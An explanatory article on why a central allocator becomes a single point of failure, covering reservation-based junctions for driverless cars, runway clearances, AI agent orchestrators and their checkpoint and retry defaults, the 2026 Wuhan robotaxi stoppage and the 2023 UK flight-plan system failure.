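# Single points of failure when AI agents rely on a central allocator for scheduling and access

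## What does a central allocator do, and when is it a single point of failure?

A central allocator is a service, program or person that decides which of several agents may use a shared resource, and when. An agent here is any system that acts without step-by-step human direction, such as a driverless car or a language model that uses tools. The resource may be a stretch of road, a runway, a block of processor time or a database record. Either two agents cannot safely use it at once, or there is less of it than the agents want. The allocator's permission to use the resource is called a grant. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops or endangers the whole system. An allocator is a single point of failure when the agents cannot act, or cannot act safely, without its grants.

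### The reservation-based junction

Road traffic supplies the standard worked example. Dresner and Stone (2004), in *Multiagent Traffic Management*, proposed replacing traffic lights with a booking system for driverless cars, and Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, developed it into a full protocol. A program called the intersection manager controls each junction, and another program, the driver agent, drives each car. They deal with each other as follows:

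1. An approaching car sends the manager a request. It gives the time and speed at which the car expects to arrive, the direction it will take, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager treats the junction as a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path across the grid, moment by moment, and notes which tiles the car would occupy and when.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager refuses. (The 2008 version tries two paths before refusing, one with the car accelerating through the junction and one at constant speed.) If the path is clear, the manager books the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration the car must keep to.
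4. A car without a confirmed reservation may not enter. It slows down and asks again.

The protocol tolerates lost messages because the car and the manager each make the safer assumption. The car acts as if it has no reservation until a confirmation arrives, while the manager treats the tiles as taken from the moment it sends one. A lost message therefore causes a delay rather than a collision. *LIDSA* (2026), a proposal for junctions without signals, notes that many later designs build on this scheme's first-come-first-served rule.

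A runway works in much the same way, with people doing the job of the programs. The pilot asks, and the controller in the tower compares the request with the other traffic, then clears the aircraft or tells it to wait. US rules make this last step as strict as it is at the junction. At an airport with a working tower, nobody may take off, land or move an aircraft on a runway without a clearance, according to the regulation in *Explicit Runway Crossing Procedure and Rule Changes*, a page from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Controllers must clear runway crossings one at a time, even on closed runways. They can also act on a prediction, as with the simulated path. A 2010 FAA notice lets a controller clear the next aircraft to land if they predict it will be far enough from the one ahead.

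A computing quota is the simplest case. A program asks for, say, 64 processors for two hours. The scheduler checks what other jobs hold and how much of the quota remains, then starts the job or leaves it in a queue. These grants are often leases, which end at a set time unless the holder renews them. Dresner and Stone's junction manager cannot withdraw a reservation once it has sent it, because it cannot be sure that the car received the withdrawal or will obey it. A lease avoids this problem because the allocator can wait for it to expire. A junction reservation is close to a lease in practice, since it covers particular seconds and is worthless afterwards, but a spoken runway clearance normally has no expiry time.

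### What central allocation buys

The first benefit is a single consistent record. One program holds the only list of bookings, so as long as the list is right, two agents cannot hold the same thing at the same time. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026) built a working model of this with four one-tenth-scale cars on a figure-eight track. A laptop controller negotiated with one car at a time and never let two reservations for the same part of the crossing overlap. The cars ran for more than an hour without a collision and stopped only when their batteries ran out.

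An allocator can also prevent deadlock, in which each agent holds something another needs and none will let go. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models from 2025 on a classic version of this problem. Five agents sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, they deadlocked in between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13.3%. The models probably deadlocked more often because identical agents that reason identically reach for the same side at the same moment.

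Taking turns, which an allocator imposes, brought the deadlock rate to zero for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, largely because it kept choosing to wait until time ran out. A fixed rule about which fork to take first also brought deadlock to zero, without an allocator, in the one model on which Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried it. An allocator can also create deadlock. In Dresner and Stone's early simulations, a grid with too few tiles made cars travelling in opposite directions compete for the same space. One car slowed down and so held its tiles for longer, which slowed the next car further, until the junction jammed in heavy traffic. Using finer grids and letting cars accelerate inside the junction both helped.

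Speed is the most studied benefit. In the 2004 simulations, which had one lane in each direction and no turns, the average car lost 0.016 seconds at a managed junction and 5.8 seconds at a traffic light with a 20-second cycle. Dresner and Stone summarised their results as "two to three hundred times better" than traffic lights. The 2008 simulations allowed turns and had three lanes on each approach. The average delay still never exceeded by more than a second the delay at an optimal junction, where cars could pass through one another.

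These figures somewhat overstate the allocator's performance. In *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020) found no study that set a deadline for the manager's computation. The simulated managers had unlimited time to compute an answer, but a real one has to respond before approaching cars reach the intersection.

Evidence from real vehicles is thinner and shows smaller gains. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran trials on a Tokyo campus with one real car and one simulated car. A roadside computer did more than grant permission: it took over the driving of both cars within 25 metres of the junction. In the comparison runs, the cars received the same information from the roadside sensors but made their own decisions, which separates the effect of central decisions from that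 of better sensing. Central control cut the average crossing time from 15.2 to 12.1 seconds and increased the distance at which the car stopped short of a pedestrian from 3.2 to 8.5 metres. The time saving of a fifth is far smaller than a factor of two hundred, but the comparison here was with two capable driverless cars and not a traffic light. Some of the gain may also be available without an allocator. At junctions with low to moderate traffic, a peer-to-peer system can keep many of the benefits, according to *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

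### When one failure becomes everyone's

Whether a central allocator is a single point of failure for a whole system depends on how many agents it serves and what they can do without it. Dresner and Stone placed a separate manager at each junction and left the rest of the driving to the cars, so a failed manager closes only one junction. They chose this design partly because a single computer controlling a city's traffic would be "a very sensitive point of failure".

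The mini-cars illustrate the second point. The algorithm that Farina and colleagues used has a fallback, meaning something for an agent to do when it can't get a valid grant. The cars are supposed to drop the central schedule and follow ordinary right-of-way rules. In the model the team built, however, a car that triggered the backup mode brought all four cars to a halt. The usual trigger was a flat battery. The controller had not failed, but one car's problem stopped the other three because they all depended on the schedule. With the algorithm's fallback, the same flat battery would have made the cars somewhat less efficient and perhaps forced them to detour around the stranded car.

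An allocator can fail its agents in three ways, and the practical difference between them lies in what the agent receives.

In an outage, the driver agent receives no reply, either because the allocator has stopped or because its answers do not arrive. The agent cannot tell which has happened, but it doesn't need to, because either way it slows the car, asks again and stays out of the junction. It can at least detect that replies have stopped, whereas it cannot detect the failure in the other two cases.

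In a compromise, an attacker controls the allocator, its credentials or the information it uses to decide, and the agent receives a hostile answer. Dresner and Stone assumed that messages would carry digital signatures, which protect against tampering in transit. But a valid signature proves only that the sender had the right key, so an attacker who has stolen the key can sign anything. An attacker who feeds false positions to a correctly working manager doesn't need the key, because the manager will sign the bad grant itself.

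The third kind is misallocation, in which an allocator that is running and has not been attacked issues a conflicting, unsafe or badly wasteful grant. The rules themselves can produce wasteful grants. Zhong and colleagues note that under first come, first served, a single car from a side road can break up a stream of traffic on the main road, and an ambulance at the back of the queue has to wait its turn. Unsafe grants are worse, and they are hard to catch because they arrive on time and in the usual form.

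In simulations published in 2008, Dresner and Stone stopped one car inside a busy junction that had six lanes in each direction and carried only driverless cars. They then counted how many cars had crashed a minute later. The average was 90.9 if the manager kept granting reservations to cross, 3.23 if it stopped granting them, and 1.77 if it also broadcast an emergency warning that every car received. The simulation was crude, in that any contact stopped a car completely, and it assumed that the manager detected the first crash at once. When Dresner and Stone delayed detection by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when none of them received the warning.

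So many cars drove into the wreckage because the driver agents ignore the vehicles they sense inside the junction. Dresner and Stone (2008) explain in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* that the agents do this because the manager packs cars so tightly that a normal crossing looks like an imminent collision. The tight spacing is also what saves time. In a version with 5% human drivers, the average pile-up was 49.3 cars. Traffic there was only a third as heavy, but Dresner and Stone also credit the wider margins that people need and say that their simulated humans did not drive in blindly.

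We can infer from these numbers that a manager that went silent at the moment of the crash would have done about as well as the one that stopped granting requests, because a car stays out of the junction whether it is refused or gets no answer. An outage at this junction would therefore have been roughly thirty times less destructive than a misallocation. That ranking holds only where an agent has a safe way to wait. A car can stop at the line, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying while its crew resolves the problem.

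### The arithmetic of shared dependence

Even a simple outage does more damage when many agents depend on the same allocator. Availability, the usual measure of reliability, doesn't reflect this because it is only the share of time a service works. A scheduler with 99.9% availability is down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots in 1,000 separate buildings could have a scheduler for each robot or share one in a distant data centre. If every scheduler has 99.9% availability, private schedulers fail independently, and a robot stops whenever its scheduler is down, the expected loss is the same either way, at 8,760 robot-hours a year (1,000 robots times 8.76 hours). But sharing a scheduler concentrates that loss in outages that stop all 1,000 robots at once, instead of spreading it across separate outages that each stop one robot.

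| | 1,000 private schedulers | One shared scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 8,760 agent-hours | 8,760 agent-hours |
| Share of time with every agent working | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Time per year with more than 10 agents stopped | about 0.3 seconds | 8.76 hours |
| Share of time with all 1,000 stopped | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

With private schedulers, an average of one robot is out of action at any moment, and somebody is nearly always dealing with a small fault. A shared scheduler may run for weeks without a fault, but all the robots stop when it fails.

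In the second row, the shared scheduler is better, because a task that needs all 1,000 agents at once would be stalled for most of the year with private schedulers. Most fleets don't need every agent at once. A delivery company with ten spare robots would hardly notice the failures in the left-hand column, but the spares wouldn't help with those in the right-hand column.

The left-hand column also describes an ideal case. A thousand schedulers that run the same software or draw on the same power supply do not fail independently, and one bad update could stop them all at once. Private schedulers are not always an option either, since a thousand of them could not manage a single junction without some way to coordinate.

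The two arrangements would be equally bad on average if harm rose in proportion to the number of stopped agents, but it usually rises faster. One reason is that spare capacity runs out. A stopped robot does little harm while others can cover its round, but a great deal once none can. Queues are another reason. Suppose that cars have piled up at a junction during an outage and that, once the manager recovers, one can leave every two seconds. The first leaves at once, the second waits two seconds, the third four, and so on, so N cars wait a total of N(N − 1) seconds after the recovery. Ten cars wait a total of a minute and a half, while a hundred wait two and three-quarter hours, which is 110 times as long for ten times as many cars.

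Harm of that kind grows roughly with the square of the number of robots stopped, so suppose that harm at any moment equals that square. With private schedulers, average harm is np(1 − p) + (np)², where n is the number of robots and p is the chance that a given scheduler is down. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, this is about 2. With a shared scheduler, either no robots stop or all 1,000 do, so average harm is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The shared scheduler therefore causes about 500 times as much harm, even though availability and expected hours lost are the same in both fleets.

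Stopped agents can also get in the way. Dresner and Stone's first idea was that every car receiving the emergency warning should stop. They found this less safe than letting cars already inside the junction carry on, because a car that would have cleared the junction became one more thing to hit. An outage that stops a fleet on public roads can similarly harm drivers who never depended on the allocator, because they get stuck behind the stopped cars.

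## Where do AI agents already depend on a central allocator?

Teams of AI agents that write code, research a question or answer customers often get their work from an orchestrator. This allocator, frequently a language model itself, splits a job into parts and decides which agent does what and when. It also allocates shared resources, including files that two agents should not edit at once, a limited number of calls to a language model, and permission to use tools such as a database or a payment system.

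There seems to be no 2026 count of how many deployed agent teams rely on a central allocator. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls central coordination "a popular agentic paradigm" but gives no figure, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside distributed and hybrid designs. Developer tools offer some indirect evidence, though they show only which designs are easy to build. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares four ways of running a long job in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In all four, a single party chooses what runs next, whether that is the main agent, a lead agent or a script.

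### One job from start to finish

In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer wants to know which files in a web application fail to check that the user has logged in. Suppose there are 200 files, each handling requests to one part of the site. The language model writes a short script that starts the workers, each a separate instance of the model, and directs them until the job ends.

The script starts one agent to list the files, then one worker for each file on the list. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a worker normally starts without the main agent's conversation, standing instructions or tool results. It has its own instructions, the project's general notes and a set of tools, and the prompt that starts it must contain everything else it needs. The worker on file 57 is therefore told to check that file. It isn't told about the other 199, so if the list left out a file,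 no worker would have the information to notice.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, base their account of central orchestrators on workers' limited view of the task. They describe the orchestrator as "a single point of control" that communicates with each worker. If it divides the task inconsistently, picks the wrong specialist or handles a complicated case badly, the fault affects every worker downstream and their combined output. The workers are unlikely to catch it because they "generally don't have visibility of the full task". Reid and colleagues reason from the design and do not measure how often this happens. The later discussion of misallocation covers measured orchestrator errors.

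The isolation of Claude Code's workers is partly a design choice. Claude Code can start a worker as a "fork", which has a copy of the whole conversation so far, and a worker with the messaging tool gets a list of the other named agents it can write to. Anthropic presents the usual isolation as a benefit, because a worker can read dozens of files without filling up the main agent's limited working memory.

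All the workers in the audit are alike, but a developer can also define specialists, such as a code reviewer and a test runner. The main agent chooses among them by comparing the task with a short description of each, so a specialist with a vague description may get no work. Every car at Dresner and Stone's junction requests its own reservation and keeps asking, but a specialist can't ask for work because it doesn't exist until the orchestrator starts it. If the orchestrator fails early, the user may be the only one waiting who can report the failure.

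In some teams, agents pass control to one another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff, in which a specialist takes over the conversation, from a design in which a manager calls specialists as tools and stays in charge of the answer. For example, a triage agent might hand a customer's question to a refund agent. The team then no longer needs the triage agent, but it still depends on whichever agent is in charge at the time.

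The workers also don't control the order of work. By default, Claude Code runs up to 16 workers at once and keeps the rest of the 200 waiting. The auditors only read files, so they can't interfere with each other, but workers that edit files can. A worker cannot tell from its prompt whether another is about to change the file it has just read. For a job that converts many files from one programming language to another, Anthropic suggests giving each worker an isolated copy, which prevents these conflicts without the need to schedule around them.

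Workers also receive their tools and credentials from above. A developer can limit a worker to reading and searching, so that it cannot alter a file regardless of how it interprets its prompt. If the developer doesn't specify a list of tools, the worker inherits every tool available to workers. Built-in workers inherit the main conversation's permissions, with some further limits on their tools, according to Anthropic's guide to them. A worker may have to wait for a person to answer a permission prompt before it can take an action nobody has approved.

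When a worker finishes, it returns only its final message. In Anthropic's sample script for this audit, a worker that fails leaves an empty entry in the results, and the last line of the script deletes the empty entries. If three workers fail, the developer gets 197 results, and nothing in them shows that three files are missing. By contrast, the report from the company's built-in research workflow lists a claim as unverified when the checking agents cannot check it, for example because of a rate limit.

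No single auditor can tell when the whole job is complete. A script stops when it reaches its last line, and a limit of 1,000 agents per run stops one that would otherwise loop forever. An orchestrator that is a language model has to judge when to stop. In the Magentic pattern of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a manager agent draws up a plan, picks an agent for the next subtask, assesses progress, and either repeats the cycle or writes the final answer. If the team stalls, the manager makes a new plan. Microsoft's sample code allows ten rounds, three stalls and two fresh starts. Within such limits, "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call," according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

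### Four allocators in one system

If the audit stops after 90 files, the cause may be in any of four places. These are easy to confuse because in each case the user sees workers making no progress.

| Allocator | What it grants | Where its state usually is | What workers do when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model orchestrator | Tasks | The model's context window, or storage the developer chooses | Start the turn again, or finish what they have |
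| Program that queues and resumes work | The next step | Its own process, unless the developer adds storage | Stop with the process |
| Gateway that rations model calls | Calls to the model | Usage counts at the provider or gateway | Retry or wait, then fail |
| Service that issues access tokens | Use of tools and data | Signing keys and permission records | Carry on until their tokens expire |

The orchestrator's state is mostly text. In the simplest Claude Code arrangement, the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time) holds both the plan and the results, and an interruption restarts the turn. An agent team keeps intermediate results in a shared task list, and the other agents keep running after an interruption. They can presumably finish their current tasks, but new assignments have to wait for the lead agent, which decides what runs next.

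OpenAI's *Running agents* describes four places where developers using its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can keep a conversation: the application, a session store the developer controls, and two services on OpenAI's servers. Several machines can share a conversation stored on OpenAI's servers, so it can survive the loss of one machine, but the job then depends on those servers for its memory as well as its model. OpenAI also distinguishes failures, such as reaching the turn limit, from planned pauses. A run paused for human approval should later resume from the same state.

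The program that queues and resumes work is ordinary software, even when it runs a language model's plan. In Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the loop that drives the agent, including its choice of tools and its handoffs, runs in one kind of component, and the calls to the model run in another. Temporal, which sells the software, promises that an application that crashes near the end of a long task will resume where it left off after a restart.

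Other frameworks can do this too, but often only if the developer sets it up:

- LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, records a run's state through a component called a checkpointer. LangChain tells developers that with a checkpointer they already have "durable execution", which can resume a run even a week later. That depends on which checkpointer they chose. The in-memory one loses every checkpoint when the process restarts, and LangChain advises using a database in production. Its Agent Server product handles the storage automatically.
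- In Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer gets checkpoints only by supplying somewhere to put them. The Python version offers memory, a local disk or Microsoft's cloud database. Microsoft's documentation also makes clear that resuming takes an explicit instruction in the developer's code, and that a component's own data goes into the checkpoint only if the developer has written the code to save it.
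- LlamaIndex runs workflows inside a single process by default. A developer can save snapshots and write the code to resume from them, or install a plug-in that records each step in a database, as LlamaIndex describes.

These defaults make sense for a demonstration on a laptop, but if a developer moves the demonstration into production unchanged, the allocator loses all its state when it restarts.

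The amount of work lost in a crash also depends on how often the program saves. Microsoft's framework saves at the end of each "superstep", a round in which several components run and the framework waits for all of them to finish. If all 200 audits belonged to one superstep, a crash during the last audit would lose the other 199, even if the checkpoints were stored in a good database.

Claude Code saves each worker's result separately. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, an interrupted job "picks up where it left off instead of starting over". But when a user relaunches a run, Claude Code reruns any worker that failed and every worker that started after it, including those that had finished. In a 200-file audit, if the worker on the third file fails and the other 199 succeed, relaunching repeats 198 audits. If a worker stalls instead of failing, Claude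 Code automatically restarts it, up to five times, without relaunching the run. The new attempt has no record of what the old one did, but any files the old one changed stay changed.

An agent needs a new call to the model for nearly every step it takes, so it depends on whatever limits those calls. The model's provider limits how many calls a customer can make, and a company may add its own gateway to divide that allowance among its teams. Frameworks handle refused calls in different ways. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies* describes an agent that makes six attempts, with waits that double from 4 seconds to 64, and then raises an error. The waits total 124 seconds, so a worker on the default settings can outlast a two-minute shortage but not a ten-minute one.

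OpenAI added settings for retrying model calls to its Agents SDK in March 2026, but developers have to turn them on. Even if they don't, lower-level software may retry the calls. OpenAI's client library makes up to three attempts at each request by default, according to Pydantic, which makes another agent framework. In Pydantic's example, the agent can make three tries at a final answer, the client library makes three attempts at each try, and the network layer makes two attempts at each of those, so a single answer can take 18 requests.

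Claude Code can wait much longer. When workers reach a subscription's usage limit, they pause, no new ones start, and the run continues automatically after the limit resets. This happens only if a person is running the session interactively, the limit resets within 24 hours, and the run has not already waited twice. In non-interactive and background sessions, which nobody is watching, the affected workers fail instead. With the sample script, an overnight audit of 200 files that hit the limit after 120 could return 120 results without reporting that the other 80 were missing.

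The last of the four allocators issues access tokens, which are credentials that give a worker temporary access to a resource such as a customer database. The database can usually check a token's signature without contacting the service that issued it. If that service stops, workers with valid tokens can carry on, but new workers can't start and those whose tokens expire can't continue. If tokens last an hour, workers renew them only on expiry and the expiry times are evenly spread, a ten-minute outage would interrupt about one worker in six.

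Storage that protects one of these allocators does little for the others. A checkpoint database lets the queuing program resume where it stopped, but the resumed workers still need model calls and valid tokens. The database also restores the orchestrator's plan unchanged, so a list of files that was incomplete before the crash will still be incomplete afterwards.

### Central designs that survive, and why companies want them

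Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns developers about the same in-memory default. Its *Multi-agent orchestration* uses "control plane" for the software that coordinates the agents, and grades systems on five levels of maturity. At level 1, the control plane often runs as a single copy with its state in memory, so its failure "loses coordination context and disrupts every agent at once". At level 2, the system saves some state, but it does not keep workflow state from end to end until level 3. At level 4, agents can finish their current work during a brief outage of the control plane. At level 5, a backup control plane takes over automatically, and the team has proved that this works.

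In related guidance, AWS warns that a long run without saved state must start over after any failure, and that a run with saved state may repeat actions when it resumes. An audit worker can read the same file twice without harm, but an agent that issues refunds might pay a customer twice. Making each step idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect, prevents this.

AWS also describes teams that prepare a fallback chain, an ordered list of substitutes for a critical agent, but never test it and so discover its gaps during a real incident. From level 4, it expects scheduled tests in which engineers cause failures on purpose. AWS treats a redundant control plane as a separate requirement because substitutes help only if something is still running that can call on them.

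AWS still prefers a central arbiter, but one that steps in only when agents conflict, so that fewer decisions depend on it. At the lowest level in its guidance, agents coordinate directly with one another, which AWS associates with deadlocks and inconsistent results. AWS gives no incident figures for any of this, and its own products appear at every level above the lowest. Its warning about state in memory is still easy to believe, because LangChain says much the same about its own software.

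Companies can also centralise for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes engineers' work on a large retailer's chatbot. The original version was a router that worked out what the customer wanted and sent each question to exactly one specialist agent. This was fast and predictable, but one team maintained all the agents inside one application, and other teams that wanted a feature such as product search had to copy it or build their own. The retailer moved to coordinators, each of which can call several independent agents for one question and combine their answers.

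The engineers also considered a group chat among the agents, but they were concerned about its performance and about how closely it would tie the agents together as their number grew. Early tests of the coordinator showed a noticeable delay even with two agents, caused partly by the coordinator's planning and partly by calling agents over a network. Microsoft published no timings. The delay may shrink, because the tests used prompts not yet optimised for the new design.

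The change shifted the retailer's dependence from the router to the coordinators and a gateway. A coordinator does more than the old router did, since it interprets the question, plans and makes the calls, and writes the answer. Any of these steps can go wrong. Two of the retailer's teams built separate coordinators on different frameworks, so if one fails, the other team's customers can still get answers. But both coordinators reach their shared agents through a single gateway, which the engineers added to check credentials and trace requests. If the gateway failed, neither coordinator could reach any of those agents.

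## What happens when the allocator stops answering, and why may a backup not help?

An agent that asks for a grant and gets no reply can stop, carry on under the last grant it received, or decide alone what to do. Each choice is dangerous in some circumstances.

### Stop, carry on or decide alone

An agent can stop safely while it is still outside the shared resource, like a car waiting at the line at Dresner and Stone's junction. If it stops inside, it keeps every other agent out, and with software this can be hard to see. Suppose an agent is moving £500 between two accounts. It takes the money out of the first, then stops because permission to write to the second doesn't arrive, so the money is in neither account. If the agent has also locked both records, no other agent can finish the transfer until the locks expire or a person removes them.

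A worker that loses contact with the allocator can safely carry on only while its last grant still keeps other agents out. Suppose an allocator leases a database record to worker A until noon, and the connection between them fails 20 seconds before noon, when A still needs 40 seconds to finish. If A carries on, it will write to the record until 20 seconds past noon. But the allocator is still working and can lease the record to worker B at noon. Both workers would then write to it for 20 seconds, and one may overwrite the other's changes. If A's clock is slow, the same overlap could happen even if A stops when its clock reads noon. A grant with no expiry time prevents the overlap, but then a worker that crashes keeps the record permanently.

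An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so US rules require a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud to keep to the route in the last clearance. This works because the controller also knows the rule, and so can predict where the aircraft will go and move other traffic out of its way. The rule offers much less protection if the control centre has failed and every aircraft is following its last clearance at once.

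An agent deciding alone needs some way to judge what the others will do. Farina and colleagues' cars were supposed to fall back on ordinary right-of-way rules, which work if every car has switched to them. A partial outage is harder to handle, because a car that has lost contact may enter the junction because it arrived first while another, still in contact, enters because it holds a reservation. At Dresner and Stone's junction, the second car would not brake, since cars with reservations ignore the vehicles they sense inside the junction. Having all the agents reason in the same way is not enough either, which is probably why the language models in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's fork experiment deadlocked so often.

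### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of cars at 100 or more. Passengers could open the doors, but some did not want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

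Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's taxi stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu repeatedly failed to reach customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The journey normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours that night. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

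Baidu has not publicly explained why the cars stopped. The police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and the company's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A column published in July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as fact but gives no source. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still hadn't disclosed it in early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that passengers could again book rides in some outlying districts.

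The stoppage is therefore not a confirmed allocator outage, but it shows that stopping can be a dangerous fallback, whatever the cause. When a driverless car can't continue its trip normally, it performs what engineers call a "minimal-risk manoeuvre". The simplest version is to brake to a halt in the lane. A better one is to pull over first, which Zhu said the cars should ideally have done. Lu's taxi left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, which suggests that it could still move and had been waiting for help or an instruction from outside.

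Stopping in the lane also works much better when one car does it than when a hundred do. Suppose a city has ten recovery crews, and each crew takes 20 minutes to clear a car. A single stopped car is gone in 20 minutes, but the last of a hundred blocks its lane for three hours and 20 minutes. Engineers who test the manoeuvre on one car at a time would not see this problem.

Chinese regulators responded to the Baidu outage by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in June. A mandatory national standard was already in preparation. The April proposal would let remote staff help after a collision or malfunction, or when a passenger asked, and would require companies to monitor the communications link, according to Sidley's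 *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

The June draft of China's L3/L4 self-driving standard bars fully driverless cars from relying on remote assistance to do the driving (Ian, 2026, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*). If communications become unstable or remote help fails, the car's own system has to handle the situation, according to 凤凰网科技. China has since published the final text, which covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027, TechNode reports.

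### One valid flight plan

A backup is meant to spare agents these choices by answering when the main allocator can't. On 28 August 2023, a backup in the UK's air traffic control system also failed, and two investigations explain why.

Controllers use each flight's route to decide who may fly where and when, so they need it before the aircraft reaches them. In the UK, a program called FPRSA-R prepares this information. NATS, which provides the country's en-route air traffic control, began using it in 2018. By the day of the failure, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the program had processed more than 15 million flight plans without causing a delay.

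The plan that stopped it was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it met all the international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had converted it to a European format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out what FPRSA-R did next:

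1. It found the waypoint at which the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit waypoint. It rejected the first two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The program treated the two as the same place, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.
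5. Because this was impossible, the program raised a critical error and disconnected itself, so that it would not send false data to controllers.

The backup took over immediately, received the same plan, processed it the same way and disconnected itself too. According to NATS, both units disconnected less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived. They had separate power supplies and data feeds and were in separate rooms, but they ran the same software.

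NATS's design requirements included a rule for duplicate waypoints that would have prevented the failure, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left it out of the code by mistake. The company told the review panel that the code had turned out to be more complex than it expected. Testing did not reveal the omission because the fault appears only when a flight plan combines several unusual features.

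Controllers could carry on for a time because their main system always holds flight data for the next four hours. But the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height, and staff had to type in the changes. They had seven terminals and could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the automatic system handled more than 800 an hour at its peak. NATS told the panel that a larger store would not have helped much, because after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand.

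The only remaining way to keep the work manageable was to let fewer aircraft take off.

| Time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both units disconnect | No limit |
| 08:59 | Engineers try restarting the software | No limit |
| 10:12 | On-call engineer agrees to come in | No limit |
| 11:00 | First limit takes effect | 360 |
| 11:47 | On-call engineer arrives | 360 |
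| 12:30 | Second limit takes effect | 60 |
| 12:32 | Last of the stored data runs out | 60 |
| 12:39 | Engineers contact the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer explains how to isolate the plan | 60 |
| 13:00 | Third limit takes effect | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 to 18:03 | Controllers ease and then remove the limits | Rising |

The first limit allowed about three-quarters of expected traffic. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions. Aircraft already in the air and those from further away kept arriving, and staff had to keep these flights' details up to date before they could add new flights.

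Restarting the system didn't help because a second program, which passes messages to FPRSA-R, kept each plan in its queue until FPRSA-R confirmed processing it. FPRSA-R had never confirmed the Los Angeles plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the two programs, FPRSA-R received the same plan and shut down again. The engineers had paused the flow of new messages, but they didn't know that this plan was waiting in a different queue, and the error log didn't identify the plan.

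The panel found several other reasons for the delay. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that nobody could do remotely. Staff followed the normal order for seeking help, so more than three hours passed before they called their most specialised engineer and more than four before they called the manufacturer. No single person was in charge of the incident.

The manufacturer found a workaround 19 minutes after joining, and automatic processing returned 89 minutes later. If the manufacturer had joined at 09:12, shortly after the first restart failed, and the work had taken the same time, automatic processing would have returned at 11:00, just as the first limit took effect. This estimate is optimistic because NATS engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer rule out several causes quickly.

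The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, many of them for several days. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Was it right to shut down?

NATS argues that the system worked as it should have, because a controller who relies on a false route could put two aircraft in danger, whereas a missing route causes delay. There were no safety incidents that day. The company also told the panel that skipping the plan and carrying on would have been risky, since the software could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many. The manufacturer added that a plan should never be discarded because later messages amend earlier ones and may make no sense if the first is missing.

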